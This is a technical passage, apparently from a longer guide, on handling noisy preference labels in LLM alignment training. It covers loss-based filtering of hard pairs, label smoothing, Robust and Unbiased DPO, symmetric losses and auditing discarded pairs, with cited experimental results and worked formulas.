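Some pairs are ambiguous because each response is better in a different respect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found explicit conflicts between such aspects in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback. They trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the pairs on which the other aspects most strongly supported the label. Training on 30% of the data, chosen this way, worked better than training on all of it. Their score adds up the gaps between the two responses on the other aspects, so a total near zero can mean small gaps everywhere or large gaps that cancel. Looking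 at the aspects separately helps, because large gaps in opposite directions point to a trade-off that a better judge would not resolve.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are wrong and the filter drops a share $s$ of the pairs, at most $\varepsilon/s$ of the dropped labels can be wrong. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a filter that drops half of the dataset must therefore discard at least as many correct labels as wrong ones, however well its score detects errors.

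Real scores do worse than this limit. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random and looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. With an ordinary reward model, 78% of those pairs had flipped labels. With their own method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, in which two reward models choose training pairs for each other, 83% did. The remaining 17–22% still had their original labels, and a filter that dropped the highest-loss 40% would have removed them. Random flips are also a fairly easy test, because many of them fall on easy pairs, where a wrong label is easy to detect.

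### Why hard pairs have more influence in DPO

Let $u$ be the margin that the model being trained gives to the labelled winner. The pair's DPO loss is then $L = \log(1+e^{-u})$, and its gradient weight follows directly from that loss:

$$\sigma(-u) = 1 - e^{-L}.$$

Ranking pairs by loss therefore ranks them by gradient weight too, and small-loss selection removes the pairs with the most weight.

| Margin for the labelled winner | Loss | Gradient weight |
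|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A correctly labelled pair that the model ranks the wrong way by 1 has 15 times the weight of one it ranks the right way by 3, so the model can learn more from a hard correct pair than from an easy one. But a pair with a flipped label gets the same high weight when the model ranks it correctly, so the benefit depends on how many of the high-loss labels are right.

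For a group of similar pairs with margin $u$, of which a share $q$ have wrong labels, the average push towards the better responses is $(1-2q)\,\sigma(-u)$. This is 0.29 for a high-loss group with $u = -1$ and 30% of labels wrong, and 0.04 for a low-loss group with $u = 3$ and 5% wrong. The high-loss group gives a larger average push per pair until about 47% of its labels are wrong.

The estimate leaves out the difference between the two responses' gradients, which the full gradient includes. This difference is small when the responses are nearly identical. The estimate also assumes that the model can learn something general from a hard pair, which is the main point in dispute.

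### Evidence for removing high-loss pairs

Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs (passes through the data) and recorded each pair's loss in every epoch. They called the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss "robust", the half with the highest average loss "non-robust", and the half with the most variable loss "ambiguous", which overlaps with the other two. They then trained a new reward model on each group and used each one to train a language model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' responses with reference answers, allowing ties.

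| Data for the reward model | Helpfulness: won | Lost | Harmlessness: won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

The robust half of the dataset gave better results than the full dataset. The published examples show why. In one non-robust pair, the user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the label favours advice on hiding it over a refusal. One ambiguous pair consists of two long pizza recipes of similar quality, although the chosen one starts by congratulating the user on an engagement they never mentioned.

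The non-robust half included some correct labels, since the model trained with it still won more harmlessness comparisons than it lost. Zhang, Jing and colleagues estimate the natural noise rate of HH-RLHF at 20–30%, so even if every wrong label fell in the non-robust half, at least 40% of the labels there would be right. No model was trained on those correct pairs alone, so the experiment cannot show whether they help or hurt.

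Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, make the stronger claim that hard pairs do harm even when their labels are correct. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and computed its loss on each pair in the other. They did this in both directions for three random splits and averaged each pair's losses. No model scored pairs it had trained on, so a mislabelled pair could not look easy just because the model had memorised it. The resulting difficulty ranking correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the order in which models learned the pairs during training.

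They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs sorted from easy to hard. Performance rose at first, then fell when training reached the hardest pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on only the easiest pairs. Using the easiest half of UltraFeedback, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

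To check whether wrong labels explained the decline, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, Argilla's 7,000-pair mix. Performance still fell, but this doesn't rule out wrong labels, because reversing a whole group reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half were wrong to begin with. If 40% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. Reversing only the labels that a separate reward model rejected raised win rates on UltraFeedback by less than one point.

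Their examples suggest that the hardest pairs differ from the moderately hard ones. Around the 60th percentile of loss, where performance began to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard. One task was to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another was to translate from Japanese into Filipino. At the highest losses, two of the three examples had wrong labels. In one, the task was to punctuate a short phrase, and the chosen response went on to describe the coast of Alaska. Six examples are weak evidence, but they are a reason to audit the top few per cent separately from the pairs just beyond the cut.

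All four models scored lower on the GSM8K maths problems after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B had the largest drop, scoring 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to formatting, since the model often gave the correct answer in a conversational style that did not match the format the test required. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's GSM8K score to 28.6%. It also raised the model's average over six tests from 58.4% to 62.1%, above the 60.5% for ordinary DPO.

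### Evidence for keeping small-margin pairs

Pang and colleagues also found that DPO works less well on hard pairs. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the trained model performed. They attribute this to DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses, which they expect to be strongest when the responses are similar.

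Their method, MixDPO, changes the training objective for those pairs. It first applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with smaller gaps. A wrong label probably does less damage in this second stage, because the model is not trained to avoid the rejected response. If the two responses are about equally good, the model still learns from one that is nearly as good as the other. This reasoning fails if both responses are poor.

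The results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval but worst on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user prompts. For Mistral 7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7% and matched Selective DPO on Arena-Hard. Mistral scored 38.5% on GSM8K with MixDPO, the same as before preference training, compared with 30.5% with ordinary DPO and 28.5% with Selective DPO.

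These gains depend heavily on the choice of pairs. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut to a rating gap of 1, which moved about 18,700 pairs into the fine-tuning stage, the length-controlled win rate fell to 6.5%. With a cut of 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as for the model before preference training. They also swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next tenth, so the hardest went through DPO. The win rate was then 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Measuring difficulty by a reward model's margin instead of the ratings gave 7.1%. The evidence therefore supports keeping a small group of carefully identified pairs for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that small-margin pairs in general are worth keeping.

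### Wide margins and coverage

A developer can also keep small-margin pairs but change how much they influence training. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used labels that record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference, and trained the model to give that pair a margin at least as wide as the other's. One version of the method uses every pair equally often as the stronger one. The other matches pairs at random, so strong preferences fill that role more often.

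The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. The version that gave weak preferences equal representation ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.2% for ordinary DPO and 71.1% for random matching. Most of the gain came from pairs with small rating gaps, and accuracy fell on pairs with large ones. In comparisons of written responses, however, the model trained with random matching beat ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, while the one trained with equal representation beat it 57.8% of the time.

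Better accuracy on small-margin pairs can therefore come with a smaller improvement in the responses. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to noisy weak preferences. When they replaced the strength labels with random ones, the test accuracy of the equal-representation version rose slightly, so the gain probably came from how often each pair appeared rather than from the strength information. The higher accuracy also did not carry over to the harder material in RewardBench, where this version scored 59.6% on Chat Hard and 69.8% on reasoning, compared with 64.5% and 75.9% for ordinary DPO.

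Theory gives a reason to care about the range of pairs as well as their margins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the fact that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the true margin. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[P\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}\right].$$

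Here $\Delta^*$ is the true margin of a test pair, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ measures how much the model could still be wrong given its flexibility and the number of training examples. The connectivity $\lambda$ measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. It is low if two scoring rules could agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, so that the training data could not show which rule is right.

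The margin in this formula is that of the test pairs, so the bound alone is not a reason to discard small-margin training pairs. Discarding them affects $\lambda$, and can lower it if the remaining pairs all contrast excellent responses with terrible ones. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected items from very bad to nearly as good as the chosen ones. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and accuracy tended to be poor when connectivity was low. In another simulation, they kept the order of the items but spread their scores more evenly, which widened the smallest margins. This improved accuracy, but by less as the number of training examples grew.

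They found a similar trade-off in real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

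SHP had the smallest margins but did better than the two safety-focused datasets, probably because it covers more of the kinds of comparison in the test. With only four datasets, other differences could also explain the result. Still, a filter that widens the average margin by removing whole subjects could make the reward model worse.

### What could explain the different results

Part of the disagreement concerns model size. Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data and estimated the best share of pairs to keep, starting from the easiest: 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. No model in this debate is larger than that, and much larger models may be able to use nearly all the correct pairs. A cutoff that suits a small judge may also be too strict for a larger model trained on the judge's labels.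 Gao, Li and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained less when they sorted its pairs by a 3-billion model's losses than when they used its own.

The training objective explains more of the difference between these results. Most experiments that found harm from hard pairs trained on them with a preference loss. Pang and colleagues found the same harm under DPO, and their gains came from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who uses only DPO therefore has little evidence for keeping the very hardest pairs, while one who can add a fine-tuning stage has some.

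The researchers also measured "hard" differently. Gao, Li and colleagues used the loss of the model being trained, while Pang and colleagues used ratings from outside judges. A pair can be hard for a small model and obvious to a strong judge, like the long addition. Gao, Li and colleagues found that rating gaps and response lengths overlapped heavily between their easy, medium and difficult groups, so neither reliably indicated how hard a pair was for the model being trained. Pang and colleagues reported a clear correlation between rating gaps and the same kind of loss. Both findings can be true, because two measures can be correlated overall and still disagree about many individual pairs.

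The results also depend on how the models are evaluated. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Selective DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO in Gao, Li and colleagues' tests but not in Pang and colleagues', which used a different judge. In Pang and colleagues' tests, its win rate without length control was still nearly twice that of ordinary DPO, so much of that advantage probably came from longer answers. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. Conversation tests can also miss a loss of mathematical skill, as the GSM8K results show.

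### Auditing the discarded pairs

A developer can find out what a filter removes with a modest audit:

1. Before deleting anything, save the discarded pairs with their confidence scores, topics and response lengths.
2. Draw about 300 discards at random and follow the same procedure as for a noise-rate audit, with at least two auditors judging each pair independently. Give them enough time or tools to check difficult answers.
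3. If the auditors agree and contradict the label, count the label as wrong. If they agree with it, count the pair as correct. If they disagree with each other or see no difference, count the pair as ambiguous.
4. Report the shares by topic, length and difficulty.

The auditors must be better than the judge at the subjects in question, or they will miss the same errors. To measure difficulty, the developer should, where possible, use both the trainee's loss on pairs it has not trained on and the rating gap from an outside judge. If the loss is high but the outside judge clearly supports the label, the pair is probably correct and hard for the trainee. If the outside judge clearly contradicts the label, the label is probably wrong.

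An invented audit might give these results:

| Topic | Discards checked | Wrong | Ambiguous | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75 | 12 | 3 | 60 (80%) |
| Factual questions | 125 | 70 | 15 | 40 (32%) |
| Creative writing | 100 | 25 | 55 | 20 (20%) |
| All | 300 | 107 | 73 | 120 (40%) |

In mathematics, the filter mostly removes correct labels, which the overall figure of 40% would not show. The 80% figure for mathematics is based on 75 pairs and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference from the other topics is unlikely to be chance. The developer could lower the threshold for mathematics and leave it unchanged for factual questions. Relabelling the creative writing pairs would help little, because most of them have no clear answer.

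Even if a large share of the discarded labels were correct, this does not prove that the filter does harm, since even a calibrated judge is right on 65% of the labels it gives a confidence of 0.65. The developer also needs to measure the filter's effect on the trained model, using hard test pairs with trusted labels, chosen before any filtering and by a measure other than the filter's own score. The developer can plot accuracy against the size of the margin, as Chittepu and colleagues did, to see whether a gain on one kind of pair hides a loss on another.

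Average accuracy can hide a loss on hard pairs. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of the HH-RLHF labels, Collaborative Reward Modeling raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4% but lowered accuracy on Chat Hard from 44.1% to 34.9%. PairRM showed a similar pattern in He and colleagues' self-training loop. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped no labels, Chat Hard accuracy hardly changed, so the damage may appear only when the labels are very noisy or the filter is strict.

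Comparing both models on the same test pairs makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose there are 400 hard pairs, and the model trained on filtered data gets 40 wrong that the model trained on unfiltered data gets right, but gets 20 right that the other model gets wrong. Filtering has lowered accuracy by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The last step is to train again with the discarded pairs restored, from the same starting model and for the same number of steps. Another run on a random subset of the full data, equal in size to the filtered set, shows whether any difference comes from the choice of pairs or only from their number. If restoring everything makes the model worse, the developer can restore only the pairs from topics with a high share of correct labels, or use the chosen responses from those pairs for supervised fine-tuning. The developer should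 evaluate each version with both a length-controlled comparison of its responses and a test with checkable answers, since a filter can improve results on one and worsen them on the other.

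## Softening, correcting or reversing doubtful labels

A developer can also keep a doubtful pair and soften or reverse its label, or change the loss so that random errors cancel out on average. Most of these methods need an estimate of the noise rate, which can come from an audit. Some are much less sensitive than others to errors in that estimate.

### Label smoothing in DPO

Label smoothing gives the marked order a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite order a probability of $\varepsilon$. Eric Mitchell, one of the creators of DPO, proposed this for preference pairs in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. If $L(w,l)$ is the DPO loss with the label as given and $L(l,w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, the new loss is

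$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w).$$

The two terms push in opposite directions. If $u$ is the model's margin for the marked winner, the pair's gradient weight is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-u) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(u) = \sigma(-u) - \varepsilon.$$

This is the ordinary DPO weight minus $\varepsilon$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(u) = 1-\varepsilon$, which means at a margin of

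$$u = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.20 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 1.39 for 0.2 and 0.41 for 0.4. Beyond that point the weight is negative, and training reduces the margin. Ordinary DPO has no such point for a single pair, so a model that can memorise individual pairs may keep widening the margin on a wrong label.

Smoothing also weakens the training signal from correct labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels really are flipped, the average push on a group of similar pairs is $\sigma(-m) - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the better response. At 20% noise, the push reaches zero at a margin of 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary DPO on the same data. The random flips already soften the labels on average, and the loss softens them again, so the model still prefers the better response, but less strongly.

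Anthropic softened labels in a similar way in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where an AI judge compares responses using written principles. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60% before training a reward model on them. By the formula above, training on a 60% label stops widening the margin once it reaches 0.41. This clamping keeps the direction of every label but discards most of the judge's stated confidence, which is sensible if that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

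### Robust DPO and its proof

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss that would equal the clean-label loss on average, even when the labels contain random flips. Their answer subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To prove that this works, let $A$ be the pair's DPO loss with the correct label and $B$ its loss with the wrong one. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

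$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$$= \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,A = A.$$

The terms in $B$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. If the two terms in the numerator were added instead of subtracted, the numerator would be the cDPO loss, so a developer should check the sign in any code or paper that offers "robust" DPO.

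The correction makes training less stable. At 20% noise, the loss multiplies $L(w,l)$ by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times $L(l,w)$. At 40%, the two multipliers are 3 and 2. The gradient weight on a single pair is

$$\sigma(-u) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

so it never falls below 0.33 at 20% noise, or below 2 at 40%. For a single pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. In a large group of similar pairs, the constant pushes from correct and flipped labels combine to leave exactly the clean push, $\sigma(-m)$. But this works only if the model treats the pairs alike. If it memorises them one by one, it can keep widening the margin on every label, including the wrong ones.

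The flips also add random variation to the loss, with a standard deviation of $|u|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for a pair with margin $u$. This is about $0.67|u|$ at 20% noise and $2.45|u|$ at 40%. For log-linear models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that Robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO does with clean labels. Im and Li's theory contains the same factor.

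In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled 10,000 pairs, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random. The same classifier then scored the trained models' reviews. After 1,000 steps, Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

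They also trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF without adding flips. Robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The true noise rate was unknown, so they tried four values of $\varepsilon$ for Robust DPO and chose the best, 0.1. They used the same value for cDPO without a separate search, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage.

### When the assumed noise rate is wrong

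Suppose the developer enters a noise rate of $\hat\varepsilon$ but the true rate for a group of similar pairs is $\varepsilon$. The average push under Robust DPO is then

$$\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon + \hat\varepsilon\,\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

If the true rate is 20% and the developer enters 10%, the push reaches zero at a margin of 1.95, which is closer to clean training than ordinary DPO gets. If the developer enters 30%, the push never falls below 0.25, and the margin can grow without limit. With this loss, a developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore enter a low estimate.

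A correct average error rate can also be wrong for most of the pairs. Suppose half of the dataset is easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half is hard, with 35% wrong. The average is 20%, so the developer sets $\hat\varepsilon = 0.2$. The push is then $\sigma(-m) + 0.25$ on the easy pairs, which never reaches zero, and $\sigma(-m) - 0.25$ on the hard pairs, which reaches zero at a margin of 1.10.

Systematic errors cause more serious problems. If a biased judge has mislabelled 60% of the pairs on one topic, ordinary DPO starts with an average push of −0.10, towards the worse responses. Robust DPO with $\hat\varepsilon = 0.2$ starts at −0.17, because it strengthens whichever order most of the labels favour, even when that order is wrong.

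### Losses that need no exact noise rate

Unbiased DPO, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, builds the flips into the model's prediction. Let $p = \sigma(u)$ be the model's probability that the marked order is the true one. With random flips, the probability of seeing that mark is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this quantity. The published version differs only by a constant:

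$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{u}+a}{e^{u}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same loss, apart from the constant, in 2024. They rejected it because its average over random flips does not equal the clean loss. However, when $\varepsilon$ is correct, the loss still reaches its minimum where $p$ matches the true preference, because the predicted share of marks matches the observed share only at that point.

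Wang and colleagues proved that this loss also gives the right answer when the developer overestimates the noise rate, but the proof assumes that every pair has a certain right answer. On an ambiguous pair, an overestimate can make the model overconfident. Suppose 70% of people prefer the gold necklace to the silver one, and the labels record their votes accurately. If the developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the loss is lowest at $p = 1$, so the model learns to be certain that the gold necklace is preferred, even though 30% of people disagree.

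Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, removed the noise rate from the loss altogether. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ is always the same constant, $K$. With random flips, its average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon K.$$

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ is constant, label flips shrink the loss and add a constant but do not move its minimum. This holds for any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, provided that the rate is the same for every pair. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(u) = \sigma(-u)$, is symmetric, but the ordinary DPO loss is not.

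Nishimori and colleagues extended the argument to errors that affect one kind of label more than the other. Their example is an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. But if the annotator always does this, the labels contain no information about quality for any loss function to recover, and the trained model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead.

Symmetric losses also recover only which response people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. With enough training, the sigmoid loss widens the margin without limit whether 60% or 90% of similar labels agree. A developer who uses the resulting model to label the next round should therefore recalibrate its confidence on the trusted set.

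The gradient weights show how these losses treat a pair whose label agrees or conflicts with the model's ranking. Apart from DPO and the sigmoid loss, which do not use a noise rate, the weights are for $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Margin for the marked winner | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO | Unbiased DPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
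| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Under unbiased DPO and the sigmoid loss, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from many flipped labels, but the model also learns little from a correct label on a hard pair that it ranks the wrong way. These losses are in effect a gradual form of small-loss selection, with the same risk of confirmation bias.

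At the start of training, every margin is zero, so each loss weights all pairs equally and cannot yet separate correct labels from wrong ones. The weights begin to differ only as training widens the margins. Unbiased DPO also takes smaller steps at high noise rates, so Wang and colleagues offer a version that multiplies the loss by $(1+\sqrt a)/(1-\sqrt a)$, which is 3 at 20% noise and about 10 at 40%.

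### Why experiments disagree about Robust DPO

Nishimori et al. and Wang et al. both tested 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Their results differ sharply for Robust DPO. The first two columns give win rates against reference responses, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and the last two give win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-5, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

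| Loss | UltraFeedback (Nishimori and colleagues) | HH-RLHF (Nishimori and colleagues) | HH-RLHF (Wang and colleagues) | TL;DR (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.5% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 54.4% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 57.0% |
| Robust DPO | 55.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 60.7% | 82.1% | – | – |
| Unbiased DPO | – | – | 85.6% | 77.2% |

Neither study found much benefit from cDPO. Robust DPO matched ordinary DPO in one study and beat it by 15 to 21 points in the other.

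One possible reason is that Nishimori and colleagues set Robust DPO's noise rate to the rate of the flips they had added, although the original datasets contain errors too. If 20% of the labels are already wrong and a researcher flips 40% of all labels at random, 44% end up wrong. Wang and colleagues instead searched for the best settings for each method.

The length and strength of training may also affect how much Robust DPO's results differ from DPO's. When margins are near zero, Robust DPO divides every DPO gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust for the overall size of the gradients, so this factor alone has little effect. If a short run leaves most margins small, the two losses will produce similar models.

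Some of Unbiased DPO's advantage probably has little to do with wrong labels. On TL;DR without added label flips, it won 86.3% of comparisons and DPO won 72.2%. But IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin on every pair and has no noise correction, won 86.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from limiting how far the model fits each pair. On UltraFeedback, also without added flips, Unbiased DPO raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 65.4% to 74.3%, while IPO reached 72.7% and Robust DPO 72.1%.

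### A separate flip rate for each pair

Errors usually vary with the content of a pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let the noise rate vary too. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the same kind of loss as Unbiased DPO but gives each pair $x$ its own flip rate, $\varepsilon_x$:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big].$$

The gradient weight is

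$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x}\,(1-p).$$

When $\varepsilon_x = 0$, this is the ordinary DPO weight. It falls to zero at $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$, so the model learns nothing from a label that is as likely to be wrong as right. Above 0.5 it becomes negative, and the model learns the opposite order. A flip rate of 0.8 has the same effect as reversing the label and setting the rate to 0.2.

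A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from six features: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. The researchers first train the regression using the language model's early predictions, then update the two models in turn. They prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly if the language model's preferences are already correct. This is a strong assumption, because the method is meant to correct those preferences.

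The features do not record which response is labelled as better, so a pair gets the same estimated flip rate whether the longer or the shorter response won. This flip model therefore could not represent the length-biased judge in the earlier audit example.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues scored the pairs with another logistic formula and flipped the labels of those that scored above a cut-off. They gave the flip model only the length features so that it would not match the source of the errors exactly. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B trained with their method ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 66.6% for the best alternative. Its win rate over the starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

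These conditions suit the method, because the features largely determined which labels were wrong. Human mistakes are less predictable. When no labels were deliberately flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 73.1% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly after training with flipping-aware DPO and 68.2% after DPO, but the win rates were almost identical, at 66.9% and 67.0%. The initial training of the flip model also matters. On another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, adding this step raised the win rate from 53–77% to 70–83%.

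### Softening only the least confident tenth

In Spread Preference Annotation, the loop in the Titanic example, the model labels pairs by its own implicit rewards. During training, Kim and colleagues soften only the 10% of labels in which the model being trained has the least confidence. They use label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for those pairs and ordinary DPO for the rest.

Smoothing is a mild correction. If the model ranks a flagged pair against its label by a margin of 1, smoothing lowers the gradient weight from 0.73 to 0.63. The researchers leave it off for the first 20% of training steps, which is useful because every pair begins the round with a confidence of 0.5.

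The trained model comes from the same model that assigned the labels, so it may repeat its mistakes. To get a more independent opinion, Kim and colleagues estimate what a more strongly trained model would predict. For each possible next token, they combine the current model's raw score, $h$, with the reference model's, $h_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}.$$

The value of $\lambda$ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in successive rounds. If training has raised a token's score from 2.0 to 2.4 and $\lambda$ is 1/2, the extrapolated score is 2.6. The calculation needs no extra runs, because DPO already computes both sets of scores.

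The extrapolated model is only partly independent of the current model. Without the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, extrapolation would multiply every margin by $1+\lambda$, and the same tenth of pairs would have the lowest confidence. Only the rescaling in that step can change which pairs are selected. It lowers a response's score more when the current and reference models' predictions differ more across the response, which will often count against longer responses.

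The ablation, which adds the parts one at a time, gave these results for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.58% | 4.72% |
| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% |
| Plus three rounds on the model's own labels | 14.41% | 19.91% |
| Plus softening the least confident tenth | 14.70% | 19.94% |
| Plus detection by the extrapolated model | 15.39% | 21.13% |

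The length-controlled rate rose by 6.4 points over DPO on the labelled pairs, and 5.4 of those points came before any noise handling. The remaining one-point gain could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues repeated two rounds of the full method with three different samples of 2,000 labelled pairs, the results ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%.

The way the model calculated its labels made a larger difference. The researchers took the model from the first round and tried several sources of labels for the second, without noise handling. Implicit rewards measured against the initial model gave a win rate of 15.1%. Measuring them against the previous round's model gave 13.7%, labels from PairRM gave 13.6%, and log-probabilities with no reference model gave 12.8%.

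The full method also helped three other models, but the gains were smaller after adjusting for length. For Llama 3 8B, the unadjusted win rate rose from 25.4% to 34.8%, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%, so most of the unadjusted gain probably came from longer answers.

### Reversing labels

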